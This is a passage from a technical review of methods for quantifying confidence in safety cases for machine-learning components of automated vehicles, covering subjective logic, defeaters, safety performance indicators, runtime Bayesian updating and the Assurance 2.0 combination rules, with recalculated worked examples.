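With the derived base rate, the expected value never falls, so even an assessor who was certain that the camera was broken would get 98%. The lower bound does fall, which is a good reason to report it. However, at a trust of 0.5 it is 0.79 with one base rate and 0.28 with the other, so readers cannot tell which value applies unless the opinion is reported with its base rate.

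Another difficulty is that G2 is false as worded, because it states that the network classifies each construction sign correctly and the network missed ten. The belief of 0.977 is an estimate of how often the network succeeds, so it describes performance rather than confidence in a claim. To get confidence, the assessor has to name a threshold for recall. Using the Beta distribution for 500 successes and 10 failures, an assessor can be more than 99.9% confident that recall is at least 95%, about 90% confident that it is at least 97%, and only about 44% confident that it is at least 98%. The opinion on A1, however, is a degree of belief about the camera. Averaging the two can make sense as a prediction for the next sign, but it does not give the probability that the safety requirement is met.

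### Discounting a recall of 98%

A sufficiency claim that copies the test result does not account for Burton's four conditions. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) reduce the result to allow for doubts about it. They use the same kind of network and sign collection, this time with 470 construction signs recognised and 10 missed. They call 98% a good value but "certainly not sufficient" for safety, and ask how far anyone can trust it.

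Their tool is trust discounting. If t is the belief that a source of evidence is reliable, the discounted opinion is

b′ = t × b, d′ = t × d, u′ = 1 − t × (b + d)

Doubt about the source reduces both belief and disbelief in a claim and increases uncertainty. This makes sense because an unreliable test is an equally poor reason to accept or reject the claim.

Herd and Burton first discount the recall by the network's calibration, which is how well the probabilities it assigns match the outcomes. They measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two, which was 0.004 for construction signs. They then discount the recall again by coverage, the share of the specified combinations of conditions (such as rain, darkness and reflections on the road) that appear in the data. They tried a range of values for coverage rather than measuring it.

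| Evidence included | Published lower bound | Recalculated 95% lower bound | Equivalent number of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 95.6% | 96.2% | 480 |
| Recall and calibration | 94% | 94% | 155 |
| The same, with 99% coverage | 91% | 92% | 87 |
| The same, with 90% coverage | 70% | 77% | 16 |

The recalculation corrects two errors. The published intervals are labelled 95% but match 99% intervals, and the calibration opinion has an uncertainty of 0.0002 where the paper's formula gives 0.004. The conclusion that a cautious assessor should assume at most 94% still holds because the two errors nearly cancel out.

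The last column shows that discounting for a belief of 0.99 in the network's calibration raises uncertainty as much as throwing away two thirds of the test images. This seems unjustified, because the Brier score comes from the same 480 images and the ten misses already worsen it, so the calculation partly penalises the network twice. Poor calibration also doesn't make the count of missed signs wrong. Coverage is a better reason for discounting, because a network may well perform differently in conditions nobody tested. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to check how well the discounted curves reflect the real statistical uncertainty.

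A single coverage figure also doesn't show which conditions are missing or difficult. Suppose 30 of the 480 signs were photographed in heavy rain, and the network missed six of those but only four of the other 450. Recall would still be 98% overall, but only 80% in heavy rain, with a lower bound just over 60%. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) argues that a single failure rate with independent trials rarely suits a learned component. It divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keeps a separate opinion for each one. An overall opinion then weights the situations by how often the vehicle is likely to meet them. For an object detector trained on driving scenes, the separate opinions revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a pooled rate had hidden. However, each opinion rests on less evidence, and the assessor still has to choose the situations.

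### How much a defeater takes away

In *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) let a defeater reduce confidence in a claim by degrees, whereas in a purely qualitative argument it either refutes the claim or leaves it unchanged. They assign the defeater its own opinion, and the more an assessor believes the defeater, the more belief the challenged claim loses.

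They define two operators for this. The "refuting challenger" moves belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. It suits specific counter-evidence, such as drivers' reports that the network misses a new design of construction sign. The "skeptical challenger" suits a defeater that only undermines the support for a claim, such as the discovery that the test set contains hardly any dirty signs, where the lost belief should become uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses only the refuting challenger to lower confidence while a vehicle is operating.

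Suppose a defeater removes 30% of the belief in G2. (The operators' exact formulas may give other amounts.) If that belief becomes disbelief, the opinion changes from (0.977, 0.020, 0.004) to about (0.684, 0.313, 0.004), and the expected value falls to 0.69. If it becomes uncertainty, the opinion is about (0.684, 0.020, 0.297), and the expected value with a neutral base rate is 0.83. The developer has to fix the network in the first case and test it on dirty signs in the second.

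fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* illustrates an older method that derives belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the number of defeaters ruled out, for example 15 of 29. Counting avoids judging how strong each defeater is, but has the same weakness as Aurora's readiness percentage. Someone who lists many trivial defeaters and rules them all out improves the ratio without making the vehicle any safer.

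### Calculating through a whole argument

The sign classifier has a single step from subclaims to top claim, whereas a real safety case has many. In their compositional semantics, Herd and colleagues give rules for carrying opinions through a complete GSN diagram. The rule depends on how the subclaims support their parent:

| Relation between subclaims | Example | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold | The network detects the sign, and the vehicle slows down | Multiplication, as for AND |
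| One is enough | Either of two backup measures prevents the harm | Co-multiplication, as for OR |
| Independent evidence for one claim | Two separate test campaigns | Cumulative fusion, which reduces uncertainty |
| Overlapping evidence for one claim | Two metrics from the same images | Averaging fusion |

Each step from a claim to its parent is open to doubt, so it also needs two conditional opinions: how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and how far if it is false. The calculation is again deduction. An assessor can treat an assumption in the same way, or leave the claim conditional on it and carry that condition up to the top of the argument.

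In the worked example, every conclusion gets the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05) if its premise is true and complete disbelief if the premise is false. With total belief in all three pieces of evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because some is lost at each step. With more realistic beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the evidence, the opinion on the top claim is (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). One subclaim has no evidence at all, but this does not lower belief in the top claim, because the argument treats the subclaim as additional support for a claim that already has some. If an assessor decided that the claim needed both subclaims, the same diagram would give a much weaker result. GSN does not specify whether a claim needs all its subclaims, so an advantage of the method is that it makes people decide.

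The team also varied the opinion on the assumption attached to the top claim, and confidence in that claim fell as trust in the assumption fell. The case they label "full uncertainty" is total disbelief (d = 1), which is distinct from uncertainty in this notation.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge two remaining difficulties. Most of the operators assume that the opinions they combine rest on separate bodies of information, which is often untrue when several metrics come from one dataset or network. The number of conditional opinions also grows with the size of the argument. A case as large as Aurora's, with almost 500 claims, would need hundreds of them, mostly from expert judgement. The team used the same figures for every step in the worked example.

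### One bound for tests, labels and use outside the intended scope

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary probability. Its example is a network that has to recognise stop signs in Germany. A dangerous failure occurs when the network misses a stop sign without warning the rest of the vehicle. The target is to show, with 99.99% confidence, that the probability of such a failure is at most 0.002 per image.

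If the test images are representative and the labels perfect, the standard formula for a proportion gives the answer. Among 100,000 images of stop signs, the network must miss fewer than 149. (The average at the target rate would be 200, and the difference is the price of such high confidence.) Kläs and colleagues then add what the test leaves out:

probability of a dangerous failure ≤ (q + e) × (1 − o − m) + o × (1 − g)

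- q is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing.
- e is the share of wrong labels. In the worst case every wrong label hides a miss.
- o is the share of use outside the intended scope, such as a trip into France. In the worst case the network always fails there.
- m is the share of misses that a runtime monitor flags.
- g is the share of out-of-scope use that the vehicle detects, for instance by satellite positioning.

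(Strictly, the first bracket after q + e should be (1 − o) × (1 − m), but with such small numbers the difference is negligible.)

| Included in the bound | Highest acceptable q with perfect labels | Highest acceptable q with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also out-of-scope use, o = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also a monitor, m = 0.30 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
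| Also a location check, g = 0.495 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

With test results only, even a label error rate of one in a thousand, which would look excellent in most projects, lowers the limit from 149 misses to 64. A developer might therefore gain more from checking labels than from retraining the network. The monitor raises the limit. It caught 85 of about 200 misses in the example, or 42%, but only 30% counts toward the bound because the sample is small.

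Kläs and colleagues assume that the network fails whenever it is outside its scope. If the construction sign classifier missed every sign whenever A1 was false, its expected success rate would be 0.89 at a trust of 0.91 and 0.49 at a trust of 0.5. The derived base rate gives 0.98 in both cases. The worst-case assumption may be too pessimistic for a slightly noisy camera, but it is a safer default when nobody has tested the alternative. An assessor can get almost the same effect in subjective logic by setting the base rate of G1 to 0.

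The bound also requires judgement. Kläs and colleagues derive o from fleet data and experts' estimates, and ask that the estimates be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level, which is very hard for an expert to do at 99.99%. If the true share of out-of-scope use were 0.002 instead of 0.0005, it would use up the whole target unless the vehicle detected some of it, whatever the test results. The team recommends using advanced detectors of unfamiliar input, but considers it questionable to claim any credit for them in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

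### False precision

All these methods are open to the objection that they turn a phrase such as "very likely true with high confidence" into a lower bound of 0.896, when nothing the assessor knows about the camera justifies three decimal places. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, lists subjectivity, precision and ease of interpretation among the problems of quantitative methods. Diemert proposes a language called Certus, in which assessors state and combine beliefs such as "very high belief" as deliberately vague quantities.

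The objection matters for the sign classifier because the bound for G1 depends largely on a judged input, even though the measured input is more precise. With a neutral base rate, doubling the number of missed signs from 10 to 20 out of 510 would lower the bound by only about 0.03. Lowering trust in A1 from 0.91 to 0.70, which might mean no more than choosing "likely" instead of "very likely", lowers it by 0.30. Changing the base rate from 0.98 to 0.5 moves the bound by another 0.10, and the paper doesn't discuss that choice.

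Supporters can reply, much as defenders of CBI do, that a figure such as 0.91 makes explicit a judgement that an argument in words would hide. Subjective logic also distinguishes a guess about the camera from a claim supported by a long series of tests, at least until someone reduces the opinion to a single figure.

That reply justifies doing the calculation, but not reporting the result to three decimal places. A fair summary of the sign classifier with a neutral base rate would be "between 0.5 and 0.8, depending mainly on how far one trusts the camera", and an approval authority could see from it what to ask about. The authority could not see this from 0.896 alone, and could not compare that figure with one from another developer whose experts used the same phrases differently. No one has shown that claims with a lower bound near 0.9 turn out to be true more often than claims with a bound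 near 0.8. Herd and colleagues warn that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it produces.

Even a precise opinion about recall would not establish how much recall the vehicle needs. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) note that it is often unclear how such metrics relate to safety requirements and how to choose target values. A highway pilot processes many successive images of the same construction sign. If the network misses 2% of images, it might miss almost no signs if the misses are independent, or one sign in 50 if it misses a sign either in every image or in none. The 510 test results are counted image by image, so they cannot distinguish between these cases.

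## Updating confidence in a construction cone detector during operation

The tests of the sign classifier cover one version of a network on one collection of images. After release, road authorities introduce new signs, suppliers change cameras and developers update the software, but the confidence in the safety case does not change. Operators can also use up a safety margin without noticing. They relax a safeguard to save time, nothing bad happens, and they conclude that the system is as safe as before. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) call this "practical drift" and compare it to keeping up with speeding highway traffic.

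A dynamic safety case links its argument to measurements from operation, so that new data can change the argument itself or the confidence in a claim. Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes "assurance measures", which compute confidence in selected properties while a system with learned components runs.

### Safety performance indicators

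UL 4600 requires developers to monitor their safety cases with safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI compares a measured value with a threshold to provide evidence about a particular claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain why the definition needs all three parts. Whether a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors, so a miss rate without a threshold is not an SPI. A measure of how smoothly the vehicle corners is also not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it.

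Lagging indicators count harm that has happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses or one of several sensors failing to detect a pedestrian. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written for the planned British regulator, also recommends both kinds and notes that leading indicators yield much larger datasets.

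Some violations are visible only in data from a whole fleet. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A fleet with exactly this incident rate would have a 39% chance of at least one incident in its first 50 million km, so a single incident is weak evidence against the claim. Three incidents in that distance would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of three or more is 1.4%.

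A violated SPI shows that its claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. This could have happened if Waymo had monitored whether its vehicles stopped for school buses only by counting injured children.

### Counting violations in ten frames

Herd and Heinemann attach an SPI to a claim about YOLOv8, an object detector that has to find traffic cones for a driving function in highway construction zones. In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The formulas used for the sign classifier convert these counts to a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The team then added an unspecified amount of uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

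The team ran the detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. For each camera frame, a monitor compares the detections with the cones present within a set distance. A frame counts as a violation if the detector missed at least half of those cones. After every ten frames, the monitor turns the counts into an opinion on whether the SPI holds.

| Violations in ten frames | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
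|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/12 = 0.833 | 0 | 2/12 = 0.167 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 7/12 = 0.583 | 3/12 = 0.250 | 2/12 = 0.167 | 0.667 |

Even a window with ten successes in ten frames has an expected value below the detector's 0.956, because ten frames provide little evidence. The window still raises confidence in the claim, because the update adds its ten successes to the earlier ones instead of averaging the two opinions.

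### A penalty that departs from Bayes' theorem

An ordinary Bayesian update would simply add the new counts to the old ones. Seven good frames and three bad ones would change the expected value from

(2,334 + 1) / (2,440 + 2) = 0.956 to (2,341 + 1) / (2,450 + 2) = 0.955

The value would fall below 0.90 only after 69 such windows in a row. Herd and Heinemann consider this too slow, because a violation may mean that the claim is false, while a window without violations is only weak evidence that it is true.

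The update therefore has two steps. It first adds the counts, as in a Bayesian update, and then applies the refuting challenger, which moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of a violation. After a window with no such evidence, the second step changes nothing, so confidence rises slightly.

The paper describes the challenger's effect but doesn't give the formula. On the simplest reading, the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief in the window's opinion, which is a quarter for three violations. The table shows the result for two starting points. The 0.05 uncertainty is an invented value for the amount the team added.

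| Starting uncertainty | Expected value at the start | After adding 7 good and 3 bad frames | After the penalty | Clean windows needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, all tests at full weight | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.716 | About 1,340 |
| 0.05, tests given the weight of 38 observations | 0.934 | 0.887 | 0.670 | About 20 |

The penalty is large in both rows, but the recovery time differs by a factor of more than 60, so it depends heavily on the amount of added uncertainty. Updating with Bayes' theorem is slow when the assessor treats 2,440 old observations as fully relevant to the present road, but the lower row shows that it need not be. An assessor who doubts their relevance can give the old tests less weight and still get a proper posterior.

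In one simulated drive, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped at once and then recovered slowly. The paper reports three further scenarios:

- In a drive with repeated violations, belief fell. Uncertainty fell too, because the evidence against the claim accumulated.
- In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell.
- In a short drive at night, some uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected too little evidence.

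The rule thus behaved as intended, but the team did not compare it with another update rule or test whether a drop in confidence gives useful warning of danger.

### What a clean frame is worth

The monitor counts a frame without any cones as a success. If a vehicle recorded 10,000 such frames on an empty highway, the expected value would rise from 0.956 to 0.991 even though the detector had not found a single cone. Developers can easily correct this by skipping empty frames.

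Cones and frames are also different units. A detector that missed two out of every five cones in each frame would have a recall of 60% but would never violate the SPI. Adding its frames without violations to the 2,334 cones found in testing would raise confidence in a recall it does not have. The monitor could count individual cones instead, or the safety case could have a separate claim about frames.

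Neighbouring frames often show the same cones from almost the same position, so they are not independent observations. If ten frames amount to one independent observation, the uncertainty of a clean window should be 0.667 instead of 0.167. This dependence can also exaggerate a failure, since one cone hidden behind a truck may cause ten violations. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive windows are independent and plan to relax this assumption. The compositional semantics of Herd and colleagues uses averaging fusion for overlapping evidence. With this method, two clean windows showing the same cones would leave uncertainty at 0.167, whereas adding the counts reduces it to 0.091.

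A harder problem is that the position of every cone is known in the simulator but not on a real road. A vehicle may catch some of the detector's errors if a cone disappears from one frame and returns in the next, or if another sensor finds an object the camera missed. It cannot catch the error if all its sensors miss the cone. That frame would count as a success, so confidence could rise while the detector was failing. People could label recordings afterwards, but then the penalty would no longer be immediate.

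A penalised belief is also not a posterior probability. Suppose every window contains exactly one violation. Under the simple reading of the challenger, with all the tests at full weight, belief would fall to about 0.41 after ten windows and keep falling towards zero. Ordinary Bayesian updating would give an expected value of 0.954, which would slowly approach 0.90, the share of frames that satisfy the SPI. A belief near zero would be reasonable for the claim that the detector never violates the SPI, but a recall of 0.956 would then be the wrong starting point. The penalised belief can serve as an alarm level, but an assessor should not use it in a formula that requires a probability, such as the one Bloomfield and colleagues use to combine doubt with a failure rate.

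### Updating the risk of an accident

Denney and Pai apply ordinary Bayesian updating and use the result to estimate the probability of an accident. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway's centreline. If the markings are hidden, the aircraft may stray and eventually run off the side of the runway. Several safeguards, called barriers, should prevent this. One disengages the network when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline.

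This barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 0.75. Operators later let the aircraft deviate further before the barrier acts, because this shortens its time on the runway. By the original requirement, the barrier then fails in four of ten taxi operations. Adding these counts gives

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714

The same data raise the estimated probability of hidden markings from 0.05 to 0.067. Together, these changes increase the probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations, a risk ratio of 1.49. The official risk categories are too coarse to show this increase. When operators also relax emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000 and the aircraft no longer meets its safety target. A rising risk ratio can therefore reveal practical drift before an accident happens.

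The counting has a flaw similar to that of the empty frames. The calculation treats all ten taxi operations as trials of the barrier, but assumes the markings were hidden only in the four where it failed. If the markings were visible in the other six, those operations did not test the barrier and should not count as successes. The barrier's reliability would then be 24/36, or 0.667. If the markings were hidden in all ten, the estimated probability of hidden markings should rise to 0.095. The risk ratio would be about 1.7 with the first correction or 2.1 with the second.

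Denney and Pai keep the alarm separate from the estimate, which seems better than the penalty for missed cones. Their SPI for the barrier allows two failures in ten operations, so four failures violate it immediately, while 0.714 remains an ordinary posterior mean. The threshold still needs care, because a barrier that worked 75% of the time, exactly as in the flight tests, would exceed two failures in 47% of ten-operation periods.

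Their prototype also passes only average values through the risk model, so it gives no measure of uncertainty for the accident probability. Denney and Pai intend to add one. They acknowledge that people may doubt such calculations for very rare events, and they have not yet explored using CBI in these cases. Using a ratio of risks reduces the problem somewhat, because an error that changes both probabilities by the same factor cancels out.

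### Separate estimates for fog and daylight

The cone study uses a single opinion for all conditions, whereas CUBICS, which Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps a separate one for each situation. CUBICS is meant for data from test drives, vehicles in service or "shadow mode", in which a component processes real scenes without influencing the vehicle.

The team first simulated a detector with a known failure rate in each of eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates had converged towards the true rates and were less certain for rare situations. They then trained another detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and measured its performance on the 10,000 validation images. The results for people were as follows.

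| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks very certain, but it can't be used to judge how the detector performs in fog at dawn. Only 22 people appeared in that situation, and Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as one that needs more data. But the 95% interval for recall runs from about 0.10 to 0.44, so even these few observations indicate that the detector does much worse there than on a clear day. The interval should be wider if several of the people appeared in the same image.

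The overall opinion weights each situation by how often it occurs. Its expected value is again 0.653 because the weights come from the same images, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled opinion. An operator can use other weights. If a tenth of the people a vehicle met were in fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector found the others at the pooled rate, overall recall would drop to about 0.61.

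A vehicle cannot always identify its situation with certainty, so CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of rain is 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather. This is reasonable when the situations have similar amounts of data, but observations from common situations can outweigh a rare situation's own data. For example, if the vehicle assigned a 1% probability to fog at dawn whenever it drove on a clear day, the 4,242 clear-day observations in the table would add about 28 successes and 15 failures to the foggy situation. Its expected recall would rise from 0.25 to 0.51, and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

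Herd and colleagues examined a similar error by assigning clear-day results to the wrong situation. This made performance in fog look better, but they concluded that uncertainty would increase and prevent overconfidence. Under their own formula, however, every added observation reduces uncertainty about the situation it is assigned to, so the false estimate for fog also looks more certain.

The number of situations is another limit. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, so each would have an average of only 24 of the 24,650 people. CUBICS also gives old and new observations equal weight, so a detector that has recently become worse can keep a favorable estimate for a long time. It has no estimate for a situation missing from the ODD.

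### What an operator can do when confidence falls

An SPI usually informs the people who run a fleet. A vehicle about to hit a cone has to brake, regardless of the claims about the detector in its safety case. Koopman and Kane note that many SPI violations require no action by an individual vehicle, and that some become apparent only later, in data from the whole fleet.

If a fleet's cone detector is failing, the operator could lower the speed in construction zones, keep the vehicles out of those zones or require a person to supervise. Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions ranging from larger safety margins to grounding the fleet. How quickly the operator must act depends on the number of vehicles and the increase in risk. Meanwhile, engineers can collect images of the cones that the detector misses, retrain it and run the new version in shadow mode before vehicles rely on it again.

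The threshold determines whether the confidence calculation adds anything to the SPI. With the simple reading of the challenger and all the tests at full weight, a single violation lowers belief in the cone detector from 0.956 to 0.876. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore trigger an alarm at every violation, and the operator could just as well watch the SPI itself. A threshold of 0.7 would trigger an alarm after four violations in the same window, or after one violation in each of four successive windows. The lower threshold is more useful because it also detects a persistent problem that never looks serious in any single window.

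Operators may also want several levels of response. Diemert suggests categories such as "OK", "Warning" and "Danger". In an example with near misses, any near miss in the last 30 days leads to a warning, and a weighted total above nine means danger. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists for a minimum period or number of observations, so that a function isn't repeatedly switched on and off. The wait partly offsets the faster response they introduced the penalty to achieve. An operator could lower vehicle speeds at the first violation and wait for more evidence before closing construction zones to the fleet.

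The operator then has to check whether the response worked. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the use of the SPIs. One detects accidents that no lower-level SPI predicted. Another detects new violations of an SPI before analysts have finished investigating the previous ones, a sign that the company can't keep up. A third detects violations that continue after a correction. Waymo's vehicles, for example, kept entering freeway construction zones after its June recall. If violations continue even after operation has been restricted, Ratiu and colleagues recommend tightening the restrictions immediately and, if necessary, grounding the fleet.

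## Calculating confidence in Assurance 2.0 after the logic is checked

The cone detector's monitor updates confidence in one claim. A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and confidence in the top one depends on how the others support it. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International have worked on this problem since introducing their method for building and assessing safety arguments in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They calculate confidence only for arguments that assessors have already accepted as sound. Their current rules are in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025).

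### Logic and defeaters come first

A step in an Assurance 2.0 argument has a parent claim, one or more subclaims and usually a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is sound. The pedestrian argument's unsupported assumption that a failure to stop can only arise in detection, decision or braking would be a sideclaim, which the developer could support with a separate argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want these conditions stated explicitly because they are often the main source of remaining doubt.

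Assessors first check that the subclaims and the sideclaim together imply the parent claim. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby reject steps in which the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, because the gap might hide a safety flaw. They also divide the use of evidence into two steps. A "measured" claim states what the evidence is, for example that the detector found 98% of the pedestrians in the test images. A "useful" claim states what that evidence means, for example that the detector finds pedestrians early enough in its ODD. Moving from the measured claim to the useful claim needs its own justification.

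Assessors can judge how much the evidence contributes by comparing its probability if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. In the earlier example, a good detector was three times as likely to pass the test campaign as a poor one. An assessor who was already 90% confident gained only about six percentage points from the pass, so the final figure alone is a poor guide to the value of the evidence.

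Critics then look for defeaters. Because the test images include hardly any children, they would attach a defeater to the step from the measured claim to the useful one. Until the developer refutes it or repairs the argument, the useful claim and every claim above it count as unsupported rather than false, since the detector may still find children well. Herd and colleagues' operators would lower confidence by degrees, whereas in Assurance 2.0 confidence is not calculated until someone resolves the defeater.

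Developers may accept a defeater as a residual doubt if they show that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with its worst consequences, stays below a threshold. Small doubts can still add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of static analysis (automated inspection of program code), where ten warnings that people have to review by hand might be acceptable but a hundred would not. When assessors later calculate confidence, they can ignore residual doubts or assign each a probability of doing no harm.

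An argument passes these checks if no credible new information would change the decision. Some uncertainty always remains, which the calculation is meant to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that checking the logic first protects their rules from the counterexamples that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found for twelve earlier methods.

### Why the product and the sum of doubts are no longer the default

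Until 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby offered two rules for a step with n subclaims:

product: confidence in the parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

sum of doubts: doubt about the parent = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, up to a maximum of 1

Here c is the confidence in a subclaim and d = 1 − c is the doubt. Both rules treat the parent as true only if all the subclaims are. The product also requires the subclaims to be independent. The sum of doubts works for any dependence between them and gives the lowest confidence the laws of probability allow.

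Under both rules, confidence falls quickly as an argument grows. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives an example in which each step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, and everything at the bottom has confidence of 0.99. By the product rule, confidence is 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, about 0.53 after three and less than 0.08 after four. By the sum of doubts, it reaches zero at the fourth level. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rules to a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. For 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, each of its seven components needed 99.3% confidence.

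A low result can be correct. Four levels of this argument rest on 256 separate items, and confidence should be 0.08 if all of them must be true and the doubts about them are independent. But it is a mistake to treat every step this way, because adding a second, independent test to back up the first would lower confidence, and deleting evidence would raise it. The result depends only on the figures at the bottom, not on how the argument uses them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore keep the old rules for steps that fit them, and also use them to flag weak subclaims.

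### One rule for each kind of support

The simplest step has a single subclaim:

confidence in the parent = k × confidence in the subclaim × confidence in the sideclaim

Confidence in the parent claim is k times the confidence that the subclaim and sideclaim are both true. The factor k expresses how strongly the parent follows from them, and is 1 if they guarantee it. By the chain rule of probability, confidence that both are true equals confidence in the sideclaim times confidence in the subclaim given the sideclaim. If the sideclaim has no bearing on whether the subclaim is true, the condition can be dropped. With k = 0.95, a subclaim at 0.8 and a sideclaim at 0.9, confidence in the parent is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684. The rule is cautious because it ignores the possibility that the parent is true for some other reason.

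For several subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the scenarios in which the parent might be false. Each subclaim rules out some of them. With two subclaims,

confidence in the parent = c₁ + c₂ − overlap

where the overlap is the share that both rule out. What remains is to estimate the overlap, and that depends on why the argument has two subclaims.

**Diverse subclaims** support the same parent by different methods. If they are independent, the overlap is c₁ × c₂, and the formula for the parent's remaining doubt simplifies to d₁ × d₂. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

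For two subclaims at 49%, the rule gives 74%, but without assuming independence the true value could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby make independence part of the sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it. If that confidence is 90%, the combined 99.5% falls to just under 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. They conclude that diversity adds little if the sideclaim is weak, but a second method should not lower the confidence gained from the first. If only independence is in question, the assessor can fall back on the 95% from testing when the sideclaim is false. That gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

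Multiplying the doubts can also count an assessor's prior twice. Suppose the assessor was 80% confident before seeing any evidence, and each method alone would raise this to the 95% and 90% in the example. If the two results are independent given whether the claim is true, Bayes' theorem gives 97.7% confidence for both together. That leaves 2.3% doubt, more than four times the 0.5% that multiplying the doubts gives. With a prior of 50%, the two calculations nearly agree.

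**Contained subclaims** overlap completely, as when a developer reruns a detector on part of the same image set. The weaker subclaim adds no confidence, so confidence in the parent claim is the higher of the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, except as a cautious limit when nobody can justify treating the subclaims as independent.

**Partitioned subclaims** each cover a separate part of the problem. Confidence in the parent claim is the average of the confidence in the subclaims, weighted by each part's share of the concern. In the paper's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, which gives 90.5%. Multiplying this by the 99% confidence in the sideclaim that the parts are separate and cover the whole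 problem gives 89.6%.

**Cumulative subclaims** build on each other. The pedestrian argument is of this kind, since the ADS can only decide to brake for a pedestrian it has detected, and the brakes can only respond to a command it has given. The chain rule again gives the combined confidence, which is confidence in the first subclaim times confidence in the second given the first, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to an argument by Barrett and colleagues that a dangerous AI system would be offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Confidence was 48% for detection, 81% for revision of the safety case and 56% for removal, and the product is about 22%. The old product rule is exact here because each figure already assumes that the previous stage succeeded. However, Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after the logic is checked, and an argument with a subclaim at 48% should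 hardly have got that far.

The next table applies all the rules to one example from the 2025 report, a step with three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims support the parent | Rule | Further inputs | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | None | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | None | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | Chain rule | 0.89 for the second given the first, 0.95 for the third given both | 0.761 |
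| Partitioned equally | Average | None | 0.85 |
| Partitioned unequally | Weighted average | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Contained | Highest figure | None | 0.9 |
| Diverse and independent | Product of doubts | None | 0.997 |

With the same three starting figures, doubt about the parent claim ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, depending on which relation the assessor picks. Picking the wrong relation can therefore cause a much larger error than misjudging a subclaim by a few points.

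### Camera and lidar in fog

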